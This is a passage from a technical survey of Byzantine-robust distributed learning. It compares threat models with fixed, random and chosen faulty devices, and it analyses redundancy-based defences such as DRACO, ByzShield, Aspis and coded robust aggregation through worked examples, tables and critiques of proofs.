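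The heterogeneity floor still applies when the attacker chooses which devices are Byzantine in each round, because the attacker can choose the same devices every time. It does not necessarily apply when the identities are random, because every device is then honest most of the time and the server eventually receives honest messages computed from all of the data. For a memoryless rule, the error in each round still depends on how much the honest messages differ in that round, whatever the cause. Giving the same data to several devices reduces those differences directly and works equally well whether or not the Byzantine devices change.

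## Checking whether random identities are the strongest case

One threat model is at least as strong as another if every defence that withstands it also withstands the other. Li, Xiao and Skoglund claim that non-persistent identities are the strongest case. By this definition, the claim holds for an attacker who can choose the devices afresh in each round, because that attacker can also keep the same set throughout or imitate a random draw. It does not hold for random identities, which are harder to defend against than fixed identities in some settings but so much easier in others that a simple defence removes the error altogether.

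### What an average over random draws leaves out

A guarantee for random identities usually limits only the average error over all draws. If two of ten devices are Byzantine in each of ten rounds, the chance that a random draw picks the same pair every time is 1 in 45⁹, or about 1 in 757 trillion. Even if the error in those runs were a million, they would add only about a billionth to the average. The average error can therefore be very low even if the error is disastrous when identities are fixed. A guarantee that holds for 99.9 percent of draws can also exclude these runs.

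### Five devices with different data

Random identities help the server in the following example. Five devices have the loss ½(x − a)², where a is 0 for four of them and 10 for the fifth. The average of the five values is 2, so the best joint model is x = 2. One device is Byzantine in each round, and we assume the server always recognises and discards its message, though no real defence can guarantee this.

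| Byzantine device | Average gradient of the other four | Where the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fifth | x | 0 |
| Always the same one of the first four | x − 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One at random in each round | x − 2 in expectation | Around 2 |
| The attacker's choice in each round | x or x − 2.5 | Anywhere from 0 to 2.5 |

If the fifth device is always Byzantine, the server never uses its data, and the model ends at 0 even if the server excludes every Byzantine message. With random identities, the server discards the fifth device's message in a fifth of the rounds and another device's message in the rest. The expected gradient is then 0.2·x + 0.8·(x − 2.5) = x − 2, which is the average gradient of all five devices. The gradient varies between rounds, so the model typically differs from 2 by about 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1 and by 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.01.

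An attacker who controls the fifth device in a fraction p of the rounds moves the resting point to about 2.5·(1 − p). Choosing the device uniformly at random gives p = 0.2, the only value that does no lasting harm.

The Byzantine device has to be drawn at random again in each round. If it is drawn only once, before training starts, the model ends at 2.5 in four runs out of five and at 0 in the other, so the average over runs is still 2 but no run ends there.

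### A defence that works only against random identities

If identities are random, the server in the example does not need to recognise Byzantine messages. It can send out the same model for 50 rounds and record the message each device sends most often. An honest device sends its exact gradient, which is the same every time, so the recorded message is the true gradient as long as the device is honest in more than half of the rounds. With one of the five devices Byzantine in each round, the chance that at least one device is honest in half of the rounds or fewer is about 1 in 100,000. The server then averages the five recorded messages and takes one step.

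This argument does not depend on the simple loss function. When devices compute exact gradients and identities are random, repetition can make the error arbitrarily small, however much the data differ, but it takes many more rounds.

The same defence does not help if the fifth device is always Byzantine, because that device can behave as if its value were −1,000, and the server would then train the model towards −200.

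No other defence can fully solve the problem with fixed identities. Suppose the fifth device's true value is 10 in one case and −10 in another, but it sends the same false messages in both. The server receives the same information, so it must give the same answer, but the right answers are 2 and −2. Aiming for a low loss on the honest devices alone does not help either, because a fifth device that reports 10 may be honest, which makes the target 2, or Byzantine, which makes it 0.

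Noise can reverse the order, making random identities harder to defend against than fixed ones. If all devices draw random samples from the same data, the server loses no information by excluding a device, so a server that keeps records can drive the error to zero when identities are fixed. When identities are random, the lower bound in the previous section implies an error floor for any algorithm whose devices compute a fixed number of gradients per round.

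Li, Xiao and Skoglund analyse devices that compute exact gradients on different data, a setting where random identities can be the easier case. Their argument that a server could identify persistent attackers over time is also weaker there. If each data subset is on only one device, a Byzantine device can consistently act as if it held other data, and the server cannot detect this from any record. Their method copies subsets to several devices, which allows cross-checks and prevents a fixed attacker from removing data completely.

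### Where the 2025 proof uses the random draw

In the method of Li, Xiao and Skoglund, the messages that N honest devices would send always add up to the full gradient ∇F. Let ḡ(t) be the average message of the devices that are honest in round t. Equation 25 of their paper is

E[ḡ(t)] = (1/N)·∇F(x(t))

where the expectation is conditional on the earlier rounds. The proof uses it to show that training makes progress. The expected fall in the loss includes the term γ⟨∇F, E[ḡ]⟩, and equation 25 turns this into (γ/N)‖∇F‖², which is never negative.

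The paper states equation 25 without deriving it, so its dependence on random identities is an inference from the proof. The appendix supports that inference. It assigns each device 1 if the device is honest in the round and 0 if it is Byzantine, then writes ḡ as the sum of the honest messages divided by (1 − α)N. Because the Byzantine set is "totally random", each device is honest with probability 1 − α. In expectation, the factor 1 − α cancels, leaving the sum of all N messages divided by N. If the fifth device in the example were always Byzantine, the honest average would be x, but equation 25 requires x − 2.

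The proof also works without this assumption, but it gives a weaker bound. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two messages that the devices would send if all were honest. Leaving out a fraction α of these messages moves their average by at most αΔ. In the five-device example, Δ is 10 and the shift is 0.2 · 10 = 2. The proof already allows for an aggregation error of up to CΔ, where C is the square root of the aggregation rule's constant. Replacing C with C + α covers the additional shift, whichever devices are Byzantine. The weaker bound holds even if the attacker chooses these devices after seeing the gradients, because exact gradients contain no randomness to exploit.

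For the trimmed mean at α = 0.2, this raises 0.94 to 1.14. The proven error floor rises by about 30 percent if the server gives each device 90 percent of the data subsets, and by about 60 percent if it gives each device 80 percent. The theorem also requires each device to hold more than about 69 percent of the subsets, up from about 63 percent. This argument, which the paper does not make, suggests that the method is safer than the paper's threat model implies.

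Li, Allouah and colleagues get a similar benefit from randomness that the server controls. In the five-device example, the server could give every device all the data and assign the five values of a at random in each round. A permanently Byzantine fifth device would spoil a random value each round, and the expected gradient of the other four would again be x − 2. In their experiments, they also randomised the tasks for the simpler robust rules they used as comparisons, so that persistent identities would not affect the results. The approach is impractical in federated learning, where people keep their data on their own devices.

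### An attacker who moves between devices

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, prove a guarantee that does not rely on random identities. Their server uses an outlier filter by Steinhardt and colleagues to estimate the average honest gradient. The attacker is adaptive and mobile, so it can use what it learned in earlier rounds to pick a new set of devices. They impose three limits:

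- At most a quarter of the devices are Byzantine in any round. The limit comes from the filter, and Data and Diggavi note that the theoretical limit is one half.
- The attacker cannot change the set after seeing the round's gradients. If it could, the remaining honest gradients might no longer be independent, which the proof requires.
- The attacker cannot alter the data stored on a device. Otherwise it could eventually corrupt the data on every device, and the training objective would become meaningless.

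Data and Diggavi minimise the average loss over all devices because there is no fixed honest group to train for. They assume that every device's true gradient lies within β of the overall average, which connects the data of honest and Byzantine devices.

Let b be the batch size, d the number of model parameters and s the margin by which α stays below one quarter. The error floor in their theorem is of order

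σ²/(bn) + β² + (α + s)·[(σ²/(bs))·(1 + d/n) + β²]

The first term is ordinary sampling noise, and the product at the end comes from the attack. Larger batches reduce every part that contains σ², but a large model may need very large batches. With a million parameters and 1,000 devices, the factor 1 + d/n is about 1,000.

The middle term, β², remains even when there are very few attackers, which seems more pessimistic than necessary. In the five-device example, β² is 64, while excluding the fifth device changes the average gradient by 2, a squared change of 4.

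The guarantee can also fail with probability up to T·exp(−s²(1 − α)n/16) over T rounds. With α = 0.15, s = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, keeping this bound below one percent requires about 26,000 devices. If every device uses all of its local data, the guarantee holds with certainty and the noise terms disappear. The ban on choosing devices after seeing their gradients then appears unnecessary, because honest gradients no longer depend on a random sample.

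Data and Diggavi's follow-up paper, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020), includes a malicious fraction of the clients in its threat model but does not mention that this set may change, so the earlier guarantee may not carry over.

### What a changing set costs the attacker

Comparing threat models at the same α leaves out a large difference in how many devices the attacker has to reach. If identities are random, the probability that a given device has never been Byzantine after t rounds is (1 − α)^t. The table gives the expected number of such devices out of 100.

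| Rounds | α = 0.01 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 11 |
| 20 | 82 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | Practically 0 |
| 500 | 0.7 | Practically 0 |

Over a long run, then, the attacker needs access to nearly every device. If that access lasted, the attacker could use all those devices at once and defeat any defence that relies on an honest majority. Random identities are a plausible model of a deliberate attack only if something limits how many devices the attacker can control at the same time.

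An attacker that chooses its devices can use a smaller pool than one that picks them at random, but the pool must include at least half of all devices over the run. Otherwise, methods designed for fixed identities still work.

Some changes require no effort from an attacker. Dorfman and colleagues mention software updates that accidentally introduce or fix vulnerabilities, and volunteer computing, where unreliable machines regularly fail. An attacker may also keep the same devices and change the names they use. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that Byzantine devices may pretend to be other participants, so a few machines could look like a set that changes in every round.

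### Ranking the threat models

The table compares the models at the same Byzantine fraction. One model is harder than another if the best possible server can give only a weaker guarantee of low loss over all the data.

| Models compared | Harder for the server | In what respect |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and fixed | Chosen | The attacker can keep one set or switch devices to escape detection |
| Chosen and random | Chosen | The attacker can imitate chance or target devices with rare data |
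| Random and fixed, with noisy gradients and the same data | Random | No device builds up a suspicious record |
| Random and fixed, with exact gradients and each data subset on one device | Fixed | The server may never receive honest messages about some of the data |
| Chosen after and before the attacker sees noisy gradients | After | The attacker can remove the most helpful honest gradients |
| A limited number of chosen changes and fixed | Limited changes | The attacker can keep one set or abandon devices that look suspicious |

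"Chosen" is at least as hard as the alternative in every row where it appears, but the two can be equally hard. For example, if all devices compute exact gradients on the same data, a majority vote recovers the correct gradient under all of these models.

When gradients are noisy and devices hold different data, whether random or fixed identities are harder to defend against depends on which effect is larger. In the five-device example, permanently losing the fifth device shifts the average gradient by 2. Attackers with random identities can hide a bias of the order of σ√α, or about 0.45σ at α = 0.2. Ignoring constants, a rough estimate is that random identities would become the harder case once σ exceeds about 4.5.

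## Allocating data redundantly so that honest devices agree

A false message is hard to spot when honest messages differ, as they do when gradients are noisy or data is heterogeneous. If the server gives several devices the same data and tells them which samples to use, the honest ones will send identical answers. Suppose three devices compute the gradient on the same batch at the same model, and two reply 1 while the third replies −2. If at most one of them is Byzantine, the third reply must be false. This check needs no records of earlier rounds, so it does not matter which devices were Byzantine then.

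The error floor for random identities does not apply here, because its proof assumes that each device draws its own samples. The shared batch is still a random sample, so its gradient is noisy, but every honest device computes the same gradient with the same noise.

### Exact recovery by majority vote

DRACO's repetition code divides the devices into groups, and every device in a group computes the same sum of gradients. The server takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the winning answers.

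Suppose there are six devices, at most one of them Byzantine in each round, and six samples whose gradients at the current model are 4, 2, 0, −2, 1 and 1. Devices 1 to 3 all handle the first three samples, so each honest device in that group sends the sum, 6. Devices 4 to 6 handle the other three and send 0. If device 2 sends −600, the first group's answers are 6, −600 and 6, and the majority vote gives 6. The total is 6 + 0 = 6, the same as without an attack. If device 5 is Byzantine in the next round instead, devices 4 and 6 outvote it.

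Two attackers in the same group could both send −600 and win the vote, so tolerating two attackers takes groups of five. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that no method of exact recovery can do with fewer copies. To tolerate any s attackers, the redundancy must satisfy

r ≥ 2s + 1

To see why, suppose that only 2s devices compute some gradient, and half of them report one value and half report another. Either half could be Byzantine, and no other device has any information about that gradient.

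The repetition code needs the number of devices to be a multiple of 2s + 1. DRACO's other code, the cyclic code, does not have this restriction. It arranges the gradients in a circle and gives each device 2s + 1 consecutive ones. Each device sends a weighted sum of its gradients, and the server uses a Fourier transform to find which sums are false.

Because the server recovers the exact sum in every round, training produces the same model as it would without attackers, with no error floor. This holds whether the attackers' identities are fixed, random or chosen. The number of copies needed depends on the number of attackers, not on their share of the devices. With 100 devices, tolerating ten attackers takes 21 copies of each gradient, and tolerating twenty takes 41. At 41 copies, 100 devices process only about 2.4 times as many different samples as a single device.

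In the tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, which used random attackers, DRACO reached the same accuracy about two to six times as fast as the geometric median on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and four to nineteen times as fast on a set of film reviews. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median never reached the 90 percent accuracy that DRACO did.

The table breaks down the time spent in one round of training ResNet-152, a large image recognition network, while five attackers sent vectors filled with −100. All times are in seconds.

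| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |

DRACO's devices spent about twelve times as long computing gradients, roughly in line with the eleven copies that five attackers require. DRACO was still faster overall because the server took three and a half minutes to compute each geometric median. Its speed advantage therefore comes partly from comparing it with a slow rule, and a faster one, such as the coordinate-wise median, would have been harder to beat.

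The devices could instead use the same computing power for larger batches. Suppose 20 of 100 devices are Byzantine and each device can compute 41 gradients per round. With DRACO, the devices cover only 100 different samples, but the server gets their exact average. If each device draws its own 41 samples, the devices cover 4,100, and the update has much less sampling noise. Attackers can then add a squared bias of up to 0.33σ²/41, or about 0.008σ², even if the server's rule has the best possible constant. Unlike sampling noise, this bias does not average out over many rounds, so giving several devices the same samples seems better when the final model has to be very accurate.

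### An attacker who knows the allocation

DETOX (Rajput et al., 2019) uses small groups even when there are many attackers. Attackers will therefore win some of the votes, so the server applies a robust aggregation rule to the winning answers. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) point out in *ByzShield* that DETOX's guarantees depend on attackers being chosen at random and making up less than 1/40 of the devices.

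Suppose there are 15 devices in five groups of three. Two attacking devices drawn at random end up in the same group one time in seven, so on average they corrupt about 3 percent of the gradients. An adversary who knows the groups can pick two devices from the same group and corrupt 20 percent in every round. Without redundancy, two attacking devices would corrupt only 13 percent.

ByzShield spreads the copies so that no two devices share much work. The server divides each batch into 25 parts and arranges them in a grid with five rows and five columns, both numbered from 0 to 4. For the part in row i and column j, it calculates the remainders of i + j, 2i + j and 3i + j after division by 5. The server assigns each of the 15 devices one of the three formulas and one of the five possible remainders, and sends it the five parts that match. Every part therefore goes to three devices. Two devices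 with the same formula share no parts, and two with different formulas share exactly one, because their equations have only one common solution. Two attackers can therefore win at most one of the 25 votes.

The table gives the percentage of gradients that attackers can corrupt. The figures for chosen attackers come from Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, who checked every possible set of devices. The column for random attackers gives the average over all possible draws.

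| Attackers out of 15 | No redundancy | Three copies, random attackers | DETOX groups, chosen attackers | ByzShield, chosen attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 27 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 33 | 24 | 40 | 32 |
| 6 | 40 | 34 | 60 | 48 |
| 7 | 47 | 45 | 60 | 56 |

The column for random attackers applies to both layouts. Each gradient has three copies on three different devices, and the chance that random attackers hold at least two of them does not depend on how the server arranges the rest. Random attackers therefore corrupt no fewer gradients on average under ByzShield's layout than under DETOX's. ByzShield's layout helps only against an attacker who chooses devices to suit the layout, and with six or more attackers it is worse than no redundancy.

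The attacker also gains nothing by switching devices between rounds. ByzShield's layout stays the same throughout training, so the same set of devices is the most damaging in every round. If the server shuffled the layout after the attacker had committed to a set, the attacker would do no better than by picking devices at random.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained ResNet-18, an image recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 devices and always let the attackers control the most damaging set of devices. Under the variance attack, with three or five attackers, ByzShield was at least 20 percentage points more accurate than both DETOX and a plain median. With nine attackers who reversed their gradients, 60 percent of DETOX's votes went wrong and its accuracy stayed at 10 percent, no better than guessing. ByzShield still reached fairly high accuracy in that test, with 36 percent of its votes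 wrong, but a variant of Krum without redundancy did better.

ByzShield was also slower, taking 10.8 hours for a full training run with three attackers, compared with 4.0 for DETOX and 3.1 for the median alone. With ByzShield, each device sends five gradients per round instead of one.

In these votes, only identical answers match, so honest devices have to return exactly the same numbers, but different machines may round differently. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure this did not happen in their tests, and suggest that if it does, a server could treat nearly equal answers as the same vote.

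### Finding attackers through disagreements

A server can also use duplicated work to identify which devices send false results. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a method called Aspis, in which the server creates a separate task for every possible group of r devices. With seven devices and r = 3, there are 35 tasks, and any two devices share five of them.

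Honest devices always agree with each other, so an honest device can disagree with at most q others, where q is the maximum number of attackers. The server flags any device that disagrees with more than q others. It immediately catches an attacker that lies to every honest device, because honest devices are in the majority.

Attackers who work together can avoid detection by disagreeing with only some honest devices. With three attackers among the seven devices, attackers have a majority on 13 tasks. To stay below the limit, each attacker can disagree with at most three of the four honest devices, so the attackers can corrupt no more than ten of the 35 tasks, or 29 percent, compared with 43 percent if each device had its own task. Detection uses only the current round, so it works even if the attackers change every round.

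The number of tasks grows quickly, reaching 2,300 with 25 devices and r = 3. Each task needs at least one sample, so the batches have to be large. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that very large batches often make the trained model worse.

A second method, Aspis+, needs far fewer tasks than the first, but it assumes weaker attackers that are chosen at random, have limited ability to work together, and change only every few rounds. With seven devices, it can use as few as seven tasks, assigned so that any two devices share exactly one. The server reshuffles the devices every round.

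Suppose two of the seven devices are Byzantine and return false results only on the task they share, where they outvote one honest device. Without reshuffling, they would disagree with the same honest device every round and never reach the three different devices needed to flag them. Reshuffling assigns a random one of the five honest devices to that task in each round, so the attackers disagree with three different ones after about four rounds on average. Konstantinidis and colleagues found all attackers within about five rounds in their experiments. If the attackers changed every round, the server could not combine disagreements across rounds in this way.

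On CIFAR-10, under the most sophisticated attacks, Aspis was up to 43 percentage points more accurate than competing methods against strong attackers, and Aspis+ was up to 19 points more accurate against weaker ones.

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Nirupam Gupta and Nitin Vaidya, 2019) reduces the computation further by checking gradients only in randomly chosen rounds. In most rounds, the devices do no duplicate work. In a checked round, the server has s + 1 devices compute each gradient. At least one of them is honest, so any false answer causes a disagreement. The server then asks s more devices for the disputed gradient, takes the majority among all 2s + 1 answers as correct, and permanently removes the devices that gave a different answer.

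With five attackers and a check in one round out of twenty, each device computes about 1.25 gradients per round on average, compared with eleven for DRACO. An attacker that sends false gradients every round has a 0.6 percent chance of going undetected for 100 rounds. False gradients reach the model in unchecked rounds, but the server needs to catch each attacker only once.

An honest device never gives a wrong answer to a shared task, so a wrong answer is strong enough evidence for a permanent ban. But bans still achieve nothing when the attackers are chosen at random each round. If five of the remaining devices are picked to attack in every round, ten checks could remove half of 100 devices, and the other 50 would be no more trustworthy than before.

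### Coded robust aggregation

Li, Xiao and Skoglund allocate data redundantly so that honest devices send similar, but not identical, messages, and then apply an ordinary robust aggregation rule. This takes fewer copies of the data than exact recovery but leaves some error.

Before training, the server divides the data into M subsets and gives r of them to each of the N devices. Any two devices are supposed to share r²/M subsets, which is the average overlap if each device gets a random selection. This is called a pairwise balanced allocation and comes from earlier work on slow devices.

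In each round, device i computes the gradients of its subsets and combines them into a single message, the coded gradient:

gᵢ = the sum of ∇fₖ(x)/dₖ over all subsets k that device i holds

Here dₖ is the number of devices that hold subset k. Dividing by dₖ prevents subsets with more copies from counting more, so the messages of N honest devices add up to the full gradient ∇F. The server applies a rule such as the median or the trimmed mean to the messages and updates the model with the result.

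In the five-device example from the previous section, four subsets have the value 0 and one has the value 10, so the best model is x = 2. Without redundancy, four devices send x and the fifth sends x − 10. If each device instead holds four of the five subsets and each leaves out a different one, the device without the value 10 sends x and the other four send x − 2.5. Redundancy therefore reduces the largest gap between honest messages from 10 to 2.5.

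If one device is Byzantine and the server uses the median, the model without redundancy settles at 0, because three honest devices always send x. With redundancy, at least three honest devices send x − 2.5, so the model settles at 2.5. The error falls from 2 to 0.5 whichever device is Byzantine, even if that device changes between rounds.

### The bound and the error floor

If all subsets have about the same number of copies, Li, Xiao and Skoglund prove that any two coded gradients satisfy

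‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² ≤ 8 · (M − r)²/N² · (β² + ‖∇F‖²/M²)

In the example, at x = 2, β² is 64 and the bound is 20.5, while the actual squared gap is 6.25. The bound shrinks with (M − r)² and reaches zero when r = M. Every device then holds all of the data, so honest devices send identical messages.

For smaller r, the bound can be less informative than the ordinary limit of 4β², which applies without redundancy. When there are as many subsets as devices and the model is close to the best one, the bound falls below 4β² only if each device holds more than about 29 percent of the subsets.

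The bound on disagreement limits the error of the aggregation rule through the constant C², and this leads to a convergence theorem. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most a term of order 1/√T plus an error floor. Divided by M², to refer to the average subset instead of the sum, the floor is about

β² · √2·C·(1 − r/M) / (1 − 2√2·C·(1 − r/M))

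The theorem holds only if the denominator is positive. For the trimmed mean at α = 0.2, C is 0.94, and the floor takes these values:

| Share of the subsets on each device | Error floor |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.0 β² |
| 80% | 0.57 β² |
| 90% | 0.18 β² |
| 95% | 0.08 β² |
| 100% | 0 |

The proven floor depends on the ratio r/M. If the dataset grows to include more subsets while each device handles the same number, the floor rises. The floor disappears if β is zero, because all subsets then have the same gradient.

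Near full duplication, the floor is probably much lower than the theorem's value. One step of the proof splits a product into two squares, and a different split makes the floor shrink with the square of 1 − r/M. At 95 percent duplication, the floor drops from 0.08β² to about 0.02β².

### Tests of coded robust aggregation

Li, Xiao and Skoglund first tested the method on a linear regression with 100 devices, 100 parameters and 1,000 subsets of one sample each. Twenty devices reversed the signs of their gradients. With r = 40, coded robust aggregation did better than the plain average, robust rules without redundancy, and redundancy with a plain average. It also did better than a server that identified and ignored every Byzantine device, because ignoring a device loses its data for that round.

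With only ten attackers, the method with r = 40 performed almost as well as training without attackers. An earlier method that recovers the gradient exactly would need r = 110. Each device handles ten subsets even without redundancy, so these values correspond to about four and eleven copies of each subset. DRACO would need 21 copies. However, exact recovery works against any attack, while the method with r = 40 was tested against only one simple attack.

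A larger r mainly sped up training when all subsets came from the same distribution, but it also led to a much lower final loss when they differed substantially.

The second test of coded robust aggregation was the MNIST experiment in which the coordinate-wise median did worse than the plain average on single-digit data. With r = 10 of the 100 subsets on each device, α = 0.2 and the same median, coded robust aggregation achieved the best results on both mixed and single-digit subsets. When each subset contains only one digit, a device with ten random subsets has images of about seven digits instead of one, so honest gradients are much more alike. Each device also computes ten times as much per round as in the methods without redundancy.

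The theorem does not explain these results. With the paper's constant for the coordinate-wise median, it requires each device to hold about 96 percent of the subsets in the regression and 98 percent on MNIST, but the devices in the tests held 4 and 10 percent. Even with the better constant that Allouah and colleagues proved for the median, the theorem would require 87 percent.

The random allocation in the tests also differs from the one in the theorem. If each device in the regression gets 40 random subsets out of 1,000, about 17 subsets go to no device. This probably did little harm, because the other samples were enough to estimate 100 parameters, but it could matter if some data were rare.

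All the attackers in these tests used sign flipping. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy call reversed gradients the weakest of the three attacks they tried. The variance attack would be a more useful test because it exploits the disagreement between honest devices that redundancy is meant to reduce. The tests also do not compare fixed attacker identities with random ones, so they provide no evidence for the claim that non-persistent identities are the strongest case.

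### Shuffled tasks and compressed messages

In the March 2026 version by Li, Allouah and colleagues, every device stores all of the data, divided into as many subsets as there are devices. In each round, the server arranges the subsets in a random circular order and randomly assigns each device a starting position, so the devices' tasks change. Each device then averages the gradients of only d consecutive subsets. Exactly d devices process each subset, and the authors prove that this keeps the honest average as close as possible to the true one.

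Let β² now stand for the average squared gap between the subsets' gradients and their mean. The expected squared distance of an honest message from that mean is then at most

β² · (N − d)/(d(N − 1))

With 100 devices, this is 0.19β² at d = 5, 0.09β² at d = 10 and 0.04β² at d = 20. Averaging even a few subsets makes honest messages much more similar, which probably also explains why the 2025 method worked well with so little redundancy.

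Shuffling makes the differences between subsets behave like gradient noise. No device is permanently associated with unusual data, but attackers can still hide a bias within the remaining spread in every round. The error floor therefore disappears only at d = N. For smaller d, it is of the order of

β² · √(κ · N(N − d)/(dH(N − H)))

where H is the number of honest devices and κ is the constant of the aggregation rule. Comparing this with the order of the floor without redundancy, Li, Allouah and colleagues estimate that d = 3 is enough for an improvement when 35 of 100 devices are Byzantine and κ is 1.5. This is only a rough estimate because it ignores constant factors, and the theorem's own condition requires d to be at least 4 in this case.

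The method was tested on a linear regression with 100 devices, of which 20 multiplied their gradients by −2. At d = 20, training went almost as well as with DRACO, which needs 41 gradients per device. The trimmed mean did better with nearest-neighbour mixing than without it. The trimming parameter was 0.1, which may mean that the server trimmed only ten values from each end although there were 20 attackers. If so, the trimmed mean's usual guarantee would not apply, and a stronger attack could have done much more damage.

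The compressed version also reduces communication. Each device sends a random selection of the entries in its message, scaled up so that the compressed message equals the full one on average. In a test with 30 attackers and d = 3, devices sent 30 of 100 entries. The method did better than all the compressed alternatives when it used nearest-neighbour mixing, but slightly worse than a method that filters messages by their norm when it used the trimmed mean alone.

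Li, Allouah and colleagues left out competing methods that rely on each device's earlier gradients, because that history can be misleading when identities change.

Compression undermines the main advantage of copying data, because two honest devices with the same gradient can choose different entries to send. The error bound therefore stays above zero even at d = N, and DRACO's votes would fail. The server could avoid this by telling all devices which entries to send.

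### Costs and limits

Exact recovery is practical when there are only a few attackers. Tolerating one Byzantine device among 100 requires three copies of the data, which an operator may well accept. If a fixed share of the devices is Byzantine, the number of copies must grow with the size of the system, and adding devices soon brings little benefit. Approximate methods need less computing, but their results at low redundancy come from small experiments with simple attacks.

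Storage can also be a problem. Devices in the 2025 method store only the subsets they work on, but the 2026 version needs either the complete dataset on every device or a server that sends out new data in each round. Sending that data would offset some of the communication savings from compression.

The server must also be free to assign data to devices, as it usually is in a data centre but not in federated learning. Konstantinidis and colleagues say that neither their method nor the ones they compare it with apply to federated learning.

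Copying also does not protect against errors that the copies share. If a training sample has a false label, all honest devices compute the same gradient from it, and that gradient wins the vote. If one supplier's firmware is corrupt, all of that supplier's devices may return the same wrong answer. An operator who buys from several suppliers can reduce this risk by assigning the copies of each task to devices from different suppliers.

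## Defending when identities change only now and then

A server that cannot give several devices the same data can still learn from each device's record if devices stay honest or Byzantine for long stretches. This happens when machines fail and are later repaired, or when an attacker moves to different devices every few hundred rounds. The difficulty is deciding how much of the record to trust.

### How far back to look

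A server with a longer record can detect smaller errors. In the earlier example of a constant error hidden in noise, a server that tolerates three standard deviations limits attackers to an error of 0.3 per round with a 100-round record, compared with 0.6 with a 25-round record. But the longer record only helps if devices keep their identities for about 100 rounds.

A device's old false gradients can still cause problems after it is repaired. If a device added 0.5 in each of 100 rounds, its sum is still off by 50 after the repair, so the server may ban it even though it now works correctly. With momentum, the server bans no devices, but a repaired device keeps sending its old false gradients as part of its running average. At ρ = 0.9, a false gradient keeps 35 percent of its initial weight after ten rounds and 0.5 percent after fifty. At ρ = 0.99, those figures are 90 percent and about 60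 percent.

Dorfman and colleagues compare how far back four methods look. The last column ignores constants and, except for DynaBRO, logarithms.

| Method | What the server's update depends on | Length of memory | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | Sums since the start of training | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | Sums since the last reset | T^(5/8) | 316 |
| Device momentum | A fading average on each device | √T | 100 |
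| DynaBRO | The gradients of the current round | log T on average | 13 |

The figure for momentum assumes that 1 − ρ shrinks like 1/√T, as the convergence proofs require. For DynaBRO, the method that Dorfman and colleagues propose, the figure counts gradients that a device computes within one round, so nothing carries over from earlier rounds. DynaBRO requires more computation, with each device computing on the order of T·log T gradients over the run, compared with T for the other three methods.

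### An attack timed to momentum

Dorfman and colleagues also construct an attack that exploits the slow decay of momentum. One of three devices is Byzantine at any time. The attacker stays on each device for a third of momentum's effective memory, or about 33 rounds at ρ = 0.99, and returns before the device has recovered.

On arrival, the attacker adds an error to the device's gradient about 49 times as large as the error it wants in the momentum. This restores the full error immediately, and smaller additions then maintain it. After the attacker leaves, the error decays for about 67 rounds but falls only by half. Although two of the three devices are honest in every round, all three momenta are therefore always wrong in the same direction, and no aggregation rule can recover the right one.

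In a test on a simple loss with two parameters over 3,000 rounds, the attack made the model settle away from the optimum at every value of ρ tested, and further away when the attack was stronger. At ρ = 0.995, the attacker needed only 45 changes of identity. When the same device attacked throughout, the strength of the attack had no clear effect on the final error.

The attack works only if the poisoned average stays on the device. Clearing the device's momentum on recovery would stop the attack, but that requires knowing that the device was compromised.

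### Why scheduled resets are not enough

SafeguardSGD resets its running sum of each device's gradients at set times, which helps if identities change at those times. Suppose three of ten devices are Byzantine, and the attacker moves to three others halfway through a window between resets. By the end of the window, six devices have false gradients in their sums and only four have clean sums. A comparison with the majority can then fail, even though every round had seven honest devices. If the attacker had moved at the reset, each window would have had seven clean sums.

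A run of 10,000 rounds contains about 32 windows of 316 rounds. An attacker who knows the schedule could disturb all of them with 32 well-timed changes. Shorter windows would each be less likely to contain a change, but the server would have less evidence in each one.

### One round of DynaBRO

DynaBRO, short for Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Optimization, is the method mentioned earlier that uses large batches only in rare rounds. One round goes like this:

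1. The server draws a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each device computes 2^J gradients at the current model. From these it forms three averages, which cover its first gradient alone, the first half of its gradients, and all of them.
3. The server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to each set of averages separately. Let R(b) be the result for batches of b gradients.
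4. The server combines the three results into g = R(1) + 2^J · [R(2^J) − R(2^(J−1))].
5. If the two results in the brackets are too far apart, or if 2^J exceeds T, the server uses R(1) alone.
6. The server takes a step with g.

Step 4 is a multilevel Monte Carlo estimate, a technique that combines cheap, rough samples with a few expensive, accurate ones.

Suppose again that honest gradients are 4, 2, 0 or −2 with equal probability, so the true gradient is 1. Four of five devices are honest, and the fifth always sends −2. The server draws J = 2, so each device computes four gradients.

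| Device | Its four gradients | First one | Average of two | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 2, −2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2, −2, 4, −2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0, −2, 4, 4 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| D | −2, 4, −2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| E (Byzantine) | None computed | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Median | | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

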